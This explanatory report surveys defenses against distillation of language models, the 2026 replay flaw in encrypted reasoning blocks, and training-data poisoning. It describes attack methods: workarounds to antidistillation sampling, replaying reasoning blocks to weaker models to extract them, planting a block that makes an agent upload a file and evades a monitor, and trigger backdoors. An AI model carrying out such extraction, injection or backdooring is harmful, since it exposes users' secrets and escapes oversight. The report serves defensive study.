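Reinforcement learning (RL) can reinforce a correct attempt only if one occurs. If the student's chance of success on each attempt, $p$, is 0.01%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing a correct one. If distillation raises $p$ to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, so RL usually has a success to reinforce even though the student still fails 19 times out of 20.

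### Answers, reasoning and grades

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation groups the methods by what the distiller asks the target model for. In the simplest method, which the Forum calls synthetic data generation, the distiller collects the target's ordinary answers and fine-tunes another model on them.

Three other methods target the teacher's intermediate reasoning, or *chain of thought*. In exfiltration, the distiller asks for that reasoning along with the answer, for instance on hard science questions. In critiquing, the distiller sends its own draft reasoning and asks the teacher to improve it, which shows how the teacher structures a solution. In autograding, the distiller asks the teacher to judge an answer and explain its criteria, the errors it found and how it weighed them. Grades are useful in reinforcement learning for tasks that no program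 can check, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The Forum's fifth method uses a *discriminator*, a model trained to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. The student trains until the discriminator can no longer do so.

A defense may cover only one of these methods. For example, hiding the chain of thought does little to protect grades, since a score from 1 to 10 has no reasoning to remove. The Forum also stresses that every method has innocent uses. Many software teams ask a strong model to grade a weaker one, and a teacher might ask for a worked solution to a physics problem.

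### Summaries and rewritten reasoning

The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini usually protect their models' reasoning by summarizing it. Their APIs return the final answer unchanged, along with a shorter account of the reasoning. Summarizing also reduces the risk that a model's raw reasoning will expose a memorized password or API key.

Showing customers a summary instead of the full chain of thought makes a model's work harder to check. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong. A company that sees only a summary may notice too late that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens they can't read.

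Another defense rewrites the model's reasoning so that it still makes sense but is harder to learn from. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a second language model to do the rewriting. To find the most damaging rewriting instruction, they had another model propose candidates and scored each by how much it lowered the accuracy of several trial student models.

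The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of math problems. The paper doesn't specify whether the 61.3% is relative or in percentage points. Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training lowered the students' accuracy further. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

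That last result probably depends on the models involved. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion, but a provider protecting its best model has no stronger one to correct it. The provider would also have to pay for a second model, and its customers would wait longer. A person who reads the reasoning to learn a method may also learn it badly, which accuracy scores don't measure.

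### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) introduced a defense that acts earlier, while the teacher model is choosing each token. The defense aims to favor tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse, while keeping the teacher's answers useful.

The provider does not know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small *proxy student* with weights $\phi$. Let $\ell(\phi)$ be the proxy's loss on a skill worth protecting, such as solving math problems. Training on a token $v$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_\phi(v)$, which makes $v$ more likely. For a small step, the effect on $\ell$ is proportional to

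$$\Delta_v = \nabla \ell(\phi) \cdot \nabla \log p_\phi(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\phi + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\phi)}(v) - \log p_\phi(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

The approximation on the right compares the proxy with a copy that the provider has made slightly worse at the skill. If the worse copy is more likely to write a token, then learning to write that token is harmful. The teacher draws its next token with probability proportional to

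$$p_T(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta_v}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. All these probabilities depend on the text so far. If $\lambda$ is zero, the formula gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, at a temperature of 1. If $\Delta$ is −2 for A and 3 for B, a strength of 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.48 and 0.52. The teacher is now more likely to output B, even though it originally gave A the higher probability. Over a long answer, such changes cause mistakes that honest customers see too. The provider also has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token.

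In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reported that the student model's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 80%. The altered reasoning looked mostly normal but had oddities such as fragments of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker conceded that filters could probably get around the defense.

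### Nine defenses against a simple attacker

Jiang tested nine simpler defenses under the same conditions. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model answered 10,000 prompts about math, code and general tasks. Jiang applied each defense to the stored answers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter student on the resulting answers, and tested it on math, programming and conversation. The last column shows how much each defense lowered the teacher's scores, averaged over the three tests.

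| Defense | Student, math (%) | Student, code (%) | Student, conversation (1–10) | Loss to honest users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 5% of answers replaced with wrong ones | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| 15% replaced | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
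| 30% replaced | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Most of the differences could be due to chance. With 500 math problems, a score near 68% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the programming test has only 164 problems. Wrong answers steadily lowered the conversation score but had little effect on the other skills. Removing the reasoning was the only change that clearly worked, and it worked only for math. Jiang suggests that code is harder to protect because a program contains its own solution logic.

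Even the math result is questionable. Removing the reasoning was supposed to leave the final answer intact, so the teacher's math score should have stayed the same, but it fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure may have deleted or damaged many of the answers, in which case the student's training data was faulty as well as short. A provider that removed reasoning more carefully would harm its customers less, but might also get less protection.

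A broader limitation is that the table does not show how much the student learned from the teacher. Jiang chose a student that was already capable and reports no score for it before distillation. If the student learned little, any defense had little learning to prevent.

### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

Jiang's attacker sends each prompt once and trains on every response. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging a defense requires specifying three limits on the attacker. The *query budget* $Q$ caps the number of requests, and the *data budget* $D$ caps the number of distinct prompts. The *interface profile* $P$ describes what the API lets a customer send and see, such as log-probabilities or full reasoning.

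Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school math problems, using the models and training setup of the original experiments. They focused on settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. In the original evaluation, students trained under the stronger of these settings did worse than they had without training on the teacher's answers. But the altered answers often contained repeated passages, and when they deleted the repetitions, every student did better than an untrained one. The deletion required no extra queries, and any competent distiller could write a program to do it.

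In a later experiment, the attacker could resend a prompt if the answer was wrong. With 10,462 requests, twice the number of prompts ($Q = 2D$), students recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest defense settings. The same defense could therefore seem to reduce student accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on how many requests the attacker could make.

Tying $Q$ to $D$ is unrealistic because honest customers retry too. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $a$, a customer needs $1/a$ attempts on average, or ten when $a$ is 10%. Stronger settings of the defense lower $a$, so customers need more attempts. Libon and colleagues estimated that, at the stronger settings, an attacker who makes only as many attempts as an honest customer needs would recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

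Some APIs offer *prefill*, which lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Starting every answer with the word "First" made the rest less erratic and raised student accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Combined with enough retries, this left the defense with almost no effect at any tested setting. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

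Retrying works best when the attacker can recognize a wrong answer, as with the math problems, which came with an answer key. Legal opinions and essays have no answer key, so defenses that change the outputs might last longer there, though Jiang's conversation scores give little reason to expect much from them.

### What survives reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues went further and let the attacker continue training with RL. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. They trained a student with half a billion parameters on the teacher's outputs at each strength, then trained it further with RL.

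All three strengths of the defense harmed the student at first. After RL, students from the 10% and 30% settings performed almost as well as one that had learned from unaltered answers, and better than one that had only gone through RL. This may be because RL can still find correct solutions to reinforce. By the pass@k formula, if the defense lowers a student's chance of solving a problem from 5% to 2%, a batch of 64 attempts still has a 73% chance of containing a success, compared with 96% before.

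The damage from the 86% setting lasted, but at that strength the teacher's answers were too bad to sell. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for most providers. If so, every setting that most providers would accept failed in this test.

They also tested an attack on summarized reasoning. A weak model, the *expander*, received the question's final answer and the summary and wrote out a full solution. Its reasoning did not have to match the hidden original, as long as it was useful for training. They first tried this with an open 14-billion-parameter teacher, whose real reasoning was available for comparison, and a 3-billion-parameter student from another model family. After fine-tuning, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the real reasoning, but on the harder math problems the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning.

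The attack gave similar results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For comparison, the researchers obtained those models' real reasoning through a flaw in how the providers protected it. They also distilled summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6, but could not make the same comparison because Google had already fixed the flaw.

These experiments show that a test that stops after fine-tuning can badly overstate how well a defense works. Ma and colleagues' rewriting tests stopped there, so their 61.3% figure is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a distiller who continues with RL. The experiments used small students and only math, where RL has a reliable way to check answers, so they don't show that a summary of a week-long software project would be equally useful.

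OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It describes an internal study of how skills relevant to cyberattacks pass from teacher to student. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see, including final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools. OpenAI then tested how much more skill the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning. According to O'Shei, students that received exact reasoning did better after fine-tuning and light RL on coding and defensive security tasks. He gives no figures for the difference.

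The two findings are compatible. More RL might have closed the gap in OpenAI's study, as it did for Javaheri and colleagues. Their attacker also expanded the summaries before training on them. Security work may also depend more on details that a summary leaves out. Summaries can still slow down a distiller, particularly one who cannot afford much RL, but Javaheri's results make summaries hard to rely on against a large AI company.

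### Proving copying afterwards

*Watermarks* leave the answers useful for training but put a pattern in them that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy.

A statistical watermark slightly raises the probability of certain tokens. Suppose the provider secretly favors half the vocabulary. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favored tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 200 tokens from a model suspected of being trained on the provider's outputs contain 120 favored tokens, that is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected count, and longer samples would give stronger evidence. The test works only if the suspected model learned the bias during training.

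Ma and colleagues instead inserted a short secret message, which links a trigger to a target phrase, into 10% of the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on this reasoning tends to produce the target phrase when asked about the trigger, so the provider has in effect planted a harmless backdoor in it.

With 20 test questions, this method identified at least 99% of copies across three students and falsely flagged at most 2% of models that had not trained on the teacher's output. The secret message survived paraphrasing and an attempt to filter it out. A statistical watermark detected 88% of copies for one student and none for the other two, and it lowered the teacher's accuracy from about 89% to 71%. An older method that replaced words with synonyms flagged nearly every model, whether or not it had trained on the teacher's output.

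Each rate comes from 100 trials, so even with zero false alarms, the true rate could be up to about 3%. That is too uncertain for a public accusation based on the watermark alone. The test also assumes that the distiller doesn't know the secret message, but some customers will find it in their answers.

A *fingerprint* identifies a particular model rather than its text. It is mainly useful when someone has taken or fine-tuned the weights, though researchers have also proposed fingerprints that carry over to models distilled from the original.

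Neither method prevents copying, but a watermark can support an investigation or a lawsuit afterward. The owner needs access to the suspected model to run the test, and a positive result does not show how the developer got the data. The developer might have bought it from a vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

### Altering answers for suspected distillers

Most of these defenses harm every customer. A provider could avoid that by changing answers only for accounts it suspects, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September 2026. Reports of their advice differ in the details. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says that when providers suspect distillation, they can vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by different routes, make the style inconsistent or secretly send the customer's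 requests to a weaker model. When they have confirmed malicious distillation, they can alter the responses without telling the operator. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, likewise reports that subtle alterations are for "high-confidence" malicious requests.

The evidence for the milder measures is weak. Varying the wording resembles Jiang's paraphrasing, which had no clear effect even at full strength. Limiting the depth of reasoning might work better for math, but Javaheri and colleagues' expander could fill in missing steps.

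Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, are more optimistic about changes of style. They designed a defense specifically for flagged users. They record a model's internal activations while it writes ordinary answers and answers in an unhelpful style, for example one that follows a wrong path before correcting itself. The average difference between the two gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1. To impose the style, they change each activation $x$ to

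$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model switches unpredictably between four styles, so the distiller cannot filter out a single pattern. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that this consistently harmed students while largely preserving correct answers. Their styles add digressions and false starts, which may explain why they did better than paraphrasing. But a student that has learned bad habits may lose them in RL, as the students of Javaheri and colleagues did.

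Sending requests to a weaker model could have a more lasting effect, because it limits the quality of everything the distiller collects, but none of these studies tested it. The main difficulty is keeping the substitution secret. A distiller could send 200 questions with known answers through a suspected account and a clean one. If the normal model gets 80% right and the substitute 60%, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The agencies report that the companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A legitimate small business with one account is much less likely to run such a test, so it is easier to deceive.

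TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also objects that the secrecy harms customers flagged by mistake. The extent of that harm depends on the detector's accuracy, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave outside the scope of their work. In the earlier example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts flagged more than four honest customers for every distiller it caught. Some legitimate customers would look especially suspicious, such as those doing authorized distillation. According to CNAS, OpenAI sells tools for this. Even a correctly identified account may carry unrelated people's questions if it belongs to a proxy network.

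The harm depends on the alteration. An inconsistent style is mostly an annoyance, but a subtle error in a program or a medical answer could injure someone. According to TNW, the agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers about the alterations, which would help only those the provider already recognizes as legitimate.

There is a serious argument for changing outputs secretly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that a ban warns the distiller, who can open new accounts cheaply, while bad data wastes the distiller's money until the student model fails to learn. That could justify secretly changing the outputs sent to confirmed malicious accounts, as long as the provider avoids dangerous errors and checks that no uninvolved users share the account. For accounts that are only suspected, an identity check or a lower rate limit seems better, because an honest customer will notice it and can appeal.

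## Protecting hidden reasoning that passes through the customer's machine

A provider that shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning may still send them the full text with each answer, as an encrypted block. The customer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request. In 2026, researchers found that they could read these blocks without breaking the encryption, because the providers' APIs accepted the blocks where they did not belong.

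### Why the customer carries the reasoning

A language model keeps no memory between requests. When the firm with the contract asks a follow-up question, its software typically sends the whole conversation again. The model may also need its earlier reasoning, for example when it pauses a task to run a search and must continue once the results arrive.

The provider could store that reasoning itself, but sending it to the customer saves storage and makes the service *stateless*, meaning any serving machine can handle a request without looking up earlier ones. It also suits customers who require the provider to retain none of their data. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains this arrangement in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 post on his blog Cryptography Engineering. He discovered Claude's "thinking" blocks when an error message mentioned a signature in one of them.

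### Authenticated encryption

The encryption has to stop customers from altering the reasoning as well as reading it, since anyone who could rewrite it could steer the model. *Authenticated encryption with associated data* does both. It takes a secret key $K$, a number $N$ used only once (the *nonce*), the reasoning $M$ and some *associated data* $A$, which is context that the method checks but does not encrypt. It produces the encrypted text $C$ and a tag $T$:

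$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, A, M)$$

Only someone with the key can compute a valid tag. To decrypt, the provider supplies all four visible parts:

$$\mathrm{Dec}_K(N, A, C, T) = M \text{ or "reject"}$$

If anyone changes even one character of $N$, $A$, $C$ or $T$, decryption fails because the tag no longer matches. So a customer can read the associated data but cannot change it without detection.

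*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes blocks whose header can contain the model's name, the block's type, a version and a key number. This header describes the block but does not tie it to a particular customer or conversation.

### The replay flaw

Green altered blocks in many ways, and the APIs rejected all of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted a *replay*, which is an unaltered block returned in the wrong place, even in a different conversation on a different account. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the encrypted block to a conversation on another account, and the model there produced the number without being asked for it. He concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers.

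A shared key also makes a repeated nonce more likely, and in common encryption methods a repeat can expose text or help an attacker forge tags. Green saw 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks and thought they were probably a bit too short. If the nonces are random, the chance that any two of $n$ blocks share one is roughly $n^2/2^{97}$, or about six in a million for a trillion blocks, so this risk was small compared with the replays.

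Green made little further progress, because the models mostly followed instructions not to reveal their reasoning. He reported his results to both companies. OpenAI called them unreproducible (he sent his scripts too late), and Anthropic saw no security implications in replays.

Panfilov and colleagues reported in early July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted reasoning blocks from other conversations, other users and, with some exceptions, other models. Each Gemini model they tested could read the others' reasoning. The same was true of Claude models, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read Fable 5's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read one another's reasoning and that of earlier generations.

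Replay between models did the most damage. Providers train their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but their smaller and cheaper models are often less protected. An attacker could send an encrypted reasoning block produced by one of the best models to a less protected model from the same provider. The API would decrypt the block for the second model, which could then reveal the reasoning.

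Because the researchers never had the original reasoning, they checked the recovered text by its length. On 120 programming problems, it usually had close to the number of reasoning tokens that the API had reported. This suggests that little was missing, though it can't confirm every word. They estimated that recovering 10,000 long pieces of reasoning would cost about $720, which is very little for a company that wants them as training data.

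### Secrets in public logs

Replay between users also exposed people who had no part in an attack. Developers often publish records of their work with AI agents with the encrypted blocks still in the files. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. Using a language model to identify sensitive information, they found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. About 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the records contained sensitive information.

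These totals include benchmark runs in which an agent worked with an invented person's details. Genuine sessions alone yielded 704 sensitive items, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of the 704, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the record, so anyone could have found them without decoding a block. The flaw itself exposed the other 64. Some may have come from the model's stored memories of the user, and others may have survived in a block after the user deleted them from the visible text.

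Asking an agent to remove secrets from a conversation can make this worse. The model lists the passwords and keys in its hidden reasoning to find them, and the user publishes the cleaned conversation with the list still inside a reasoning block. The user can't inspect the block, and its summary doesn't reliably describe the contents. For one math problem, the summary described a step-by-step solution, but the recovered reasoning stated the correct answer before any attempt to work it out. Anyone who publishes such a conversation should delete the reasoning blocks first.

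An attacker can also use a block to insert hidden text into someone else's session. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by adding a block containing a harmful instruction to a saved agent session. When they resumed the session as a victim would, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and uploaded a file to the attacker's server. A monitor that reads only the visible conversation would have missed the instruction.

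The researchers told the providers about the attacks before publishing and could not repeat them afterward. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI responded to the July extraction campaign by closing the path that let one user recover another's reasoning.

### Binding a block to its conversation

One repair puts the missing context into the associated data. Suppose the firm is organization 17, and it is using a provider's large model in conversation 5. When the model reasons about the contract, the provider encrypts the result with

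$$A = (\text{organization } 17,\ \text{conversation } 5,\ \text{large model},\ h)$$

where $h$ is a hash of all the preceding turns. When a block comes back, the API works out the same four values from the new request. The API key identifies the organization, the request names the conversation and the model, and the API hashes the turns that precede the block. It compares these values with the ones in the header and rejects the block if any differ. An attacker could edit the header to say "organization 42", but then the tag would not fit.

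| Use of the block | Organization | Conversation | Model | Preceding turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm asks a follow-up question | Same | Same | Same | Same | Accepted |
| A stranger copies the whole conversation into another account | Different | Same | Same | Same | Rejected |
| The firm moves the block to a new conversation | Same | Different | Same | Different | Rejected |
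| The firm sends the conversation to a smaller model | Same | Same | Different | Same | Rejected |
| The firm rewrites an earlier message | Same | Same | Same | Different | Rejected |
| The firm asks the large model to reveal its reasoning | Same | Same | Same | Same | Accepted |

The organization check is the easiest to add because the API already identifies the caller. It protects people who published their logs, but it doesn't stop a distiller who generates and replays blocks within one account. The model check matters more against that distiller because it prevents them from replaying a block to a less protected model.

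The conversation number adds little protection by itself, because in a stateless service the customer supplies it, so an attacker can reuse an old number with different messages. The hash detects this, since changing the earlier messages changes $h$.

### What binding breaks

Some of the actions in the table also occur in ordinary use. A developer may start a task with an expensive model and finish it with a cheaper one, and a provider may reroute requests when a model is overloaded. Under strict binding, the second model cannot read the first one's reasoning and must work from the visible conversation alone.

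A provider could allow some switches between models, for instance from a weaker model to a better-protected one. But a model's age is a poor guide to how well it is protected. The smaller GPT-5.6 models belonged to the same generation as the largest one, so a rule that excluded only older models would still have let them read the largest model's reasoning.

Agent software often uses *compaction* on long conversations, replacing old turns with a summary so that the conversation fits within the model's input limit. If the software replaces turns 1 to 30 of a 40-turn conversation, the turns before every later block have changed, so the hashes no longer match and the API rejects all the reasoning from turns 31 to 40. Forking, which means copying a conversation to try two continuations, also fails if the copy gets a new conversation number.

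Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose a looser link, in which each block depends on the user, the session and the block immediately before it. To handle compaction, they add a *Merkle tree*. The provider hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Anyone can prove that a block belongs to the tree by supplying one hash from each level, or ten hashes for 1,024 blocks. The provider can verify the blocks that survive compaction by keeping only the root, or a few roots of smaller trees. A fork keeps the tree up to the point where it branches off.

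This preserves more legitimate uses but checks less. A chain made only of reasoning blocks would not reveal that someone had rewritten the user's messages between them. The researchers also concede that an attacker could replay an entire conversation in order, but they argue that needing the whole session instead of a single block makes large-scale extraction much more expensive. They give no measurements of the scheme's cost or effectiveness.

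OpenAI has since adopted a form of binding. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the GPT-6.2 models tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker protection can't read it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. This seems better than refusing the whole request because the conversation can continue, though the model may have to repeat some work.

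### Storing, revoking or deleting the reasoning

With server-side storage, the provider sends the customer a random identifier instead of the block and uses it to look up the reasoning. A published log then contains nothing to decrypt. This prevents replay only if the server also checks which account and model are using the identifier. Panfilov and colleagues say server-side storage rules out replay altogether, but without that check, any account could replay the reasoning by using its identifier with any model.

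Storage is affordable. A 12,000-token piece of reasoning takes up about 50 kilobytes, so a billion of them would fill about 50 terabytes. The bigger drawbacks are that finding the right text for every request adds complexity and that the service would retain customer data. A provider could store reasoning for most customers and use bound blocks for those who forbid storage.

*Revocation* means refusing to decrypt particular blocks, or all blocks made with a particular key. It is the only remedy for blocks that are already public, because nobody can add an owner to them. Retiring the old key makes every block made with it unreadable, but it also disrupts long tasks that customers have paused and mean to resume. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a limited period in which the provider accepts both old and new blocks and reissues old ones to their verified owners. This period should be short, because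 published blocks could remain exposed until it ends.

They also suggest that an API should never accept the same block twice. This is hard to reconcile with a stateless service, in which the customer's software sends earlier blocks back with every new request. The provider would have to remember which blocks it had already seen and distinguish these legitimate returns from replays.

The simplest option is to delete the reasoning after each turn. Several providers support this, and it leaves no reasoning in old logs for an attacker to steal. It also avoids the problems with compaction and model switching. But the model loses its earlier work, which could matter in a long programming task. If the model stops to use a tool in the middle of a turn, the reasoning still has to be stored somewhere until the result arrives.

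How much inconvenience is justified to protect hidden reasoning depends partly on how much a student model gains from the exact reasoning. OKDIARIO reports that in OpenAI's study, this advantage lasted through further training only at the largest computing budget tested.

### The model still has to read the text

In the last row of the table, the right customer returns the right block to the right model. This is not a replay, and the API must decrypt the block for the conversation to continue. The model can then read the reasoning and can be tricked into revealing it. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best.

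Other defenses have to cover this case. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, but still explain an answer when a customer legitimately asks. Classifiers check the input for extraction attempts and the output, including data a model sends to its tools, for leaked reasoning. OpenAI also holds back streamed text that might expose reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from internal tests of these measures. In the first, automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. In a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Both tests combine results from six attacking models.

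Panfilov and colleagues could no longer repeat their attacks in August, yet OpenAI's attackers succeeded 54% of the time against a model released in September, so a failed attack proves little. The new figures have the same weakness because they cover only the attacks OpenAI tried. OpenAI also changed the model and several safeguards together, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from binding. Binding probably contributed little in the second test, where the attacker has no old block to replay.

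Even a low success rate may not stop a large campaign. If each attempt yields at most one piece of reasoning, collecting 10,000 pieces from earlier requests would have taken about 18,500 attempts at a 54% success rate and would now take 5 million at 0.2%. Attacking the current request instead would take about 1.1 million attempts. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign reached that scale within days. But each failed attempt also gives the classifiers another chance to identify the account, so the lower success rate provides more protection than the increase in attempts alone.

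These results also apply only where the safeguards are running. In September, OpenAI was still working to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same level of protection, and an attacker has good reason to look for the access route with the weakest checks.

Some information leaks even if the model never reveals any of its reasoning. In a post on Cryptography Engineering, Green describes hiding a secret in an application's instructions and getting the model to think longer when a given bit of the secret was 1. Both the length of the encrypted block and the response time then revealed the bit. The method is slow, since he used 80 trials to read a single byte, but better encryption would not prevent it. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but customers could still measure the delay.

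## Controlling who can write to the data a model learns from

An attacker who wants to influence a model rather than copy it has to write something the model will later learn from or read. Providers deliberately accept outside content through several channels because they need web pages and ratings for training and documents for the model to consult.

### The write paths

| Write path | Who can write | What changes | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
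|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page | Weights | After the next large training run, often months later | Retrain without the page |
| Purchased datasets | The vendor, its staff and its suppliers | Weights | After the next training run that uses them | Drop the dataset and retrain |
| Labelers | Contractors who write or rate example answers | Weights | After the next round of fine-tuning | Return to earlier weights and leave out that person's work |
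| User feedback | Anyone who can rate an answer | Weights | After the next update that uses ratings | Return to earlier weights and leave out those accounts |
| Fine-tuning uploads | A customer, or anyone who can alter the customer's file | Weights of one copy | When the job finishes, often within hours | Delete the copy |
| Retrieval database | Anyone who can add a document | Text the model reads | Once the system has indexed the document | Delete the document |
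| Stored memory | The user, and sometimes any page or email an agent reads | Text the model reads | In the next session that recalls it | Delete the memory and any notes based on it |

Deleting planted text is enough if the model only reads it and doesn't train on it, but poisoned weights are much harder to repair. Training spreads each example's influence over many weights, and no reliable method removes it afterward. The owner usually has to restore weights saved before the model trained on the poisoned data and repeat the training without that data, which is possible only if someone recorded where the data came from.

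If a provider trains on saved conversations, a false statement that an agent recalled from a poisoned memory may also end up in the next model's weights.

### How a model learns a backdoor

In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a developer fine-tunes a small open model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Some of the questions include a wrong guess, such as Quito, and the training answers correct it. An attacker then adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to a fraction of the examples and changes their answers to agree with the guess. The model still corrects wrong guesses when the phrase is absent, but it agrees with nearly every wrong guess that follows the phrase. Its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, so an ordinary test shows nothing unusual.

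A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how this happens. Let $t$ be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the probability of agreeing with a wrong guess be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $a$ is the general tendency to agree, and $b$ is the extra effect of the phrase. In every poisoned example $t$ is 1, so each training step on these examples raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Training on poisoned examples alone might raise both from 0 to 2. The model would then agree 98% of the time when the phrase is present and 88% when it is absent, and its owner would soon notice. Clean examples, where $t$ is 0, lower $a$ and don't change $b$. Training on both kinds might produce $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, which gives 98% agreement with the phrase present and 2% with it absent.

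In this toy model, the clean examples turn a clumsy change into a hidden one. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models and an image classifier. A small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A screener who judges each example separately can therefore underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

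### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents, regardless of the size of the training set. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

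The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every model size. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behavior is harmless, and they could measure it without further training.

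They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Using 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

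Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning API.

A possible reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so in the toy model, adding more of them never lowers $b$. In real networks, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean data may still affect the backdoor. In another of the team's experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

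The share of poisoned data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share.

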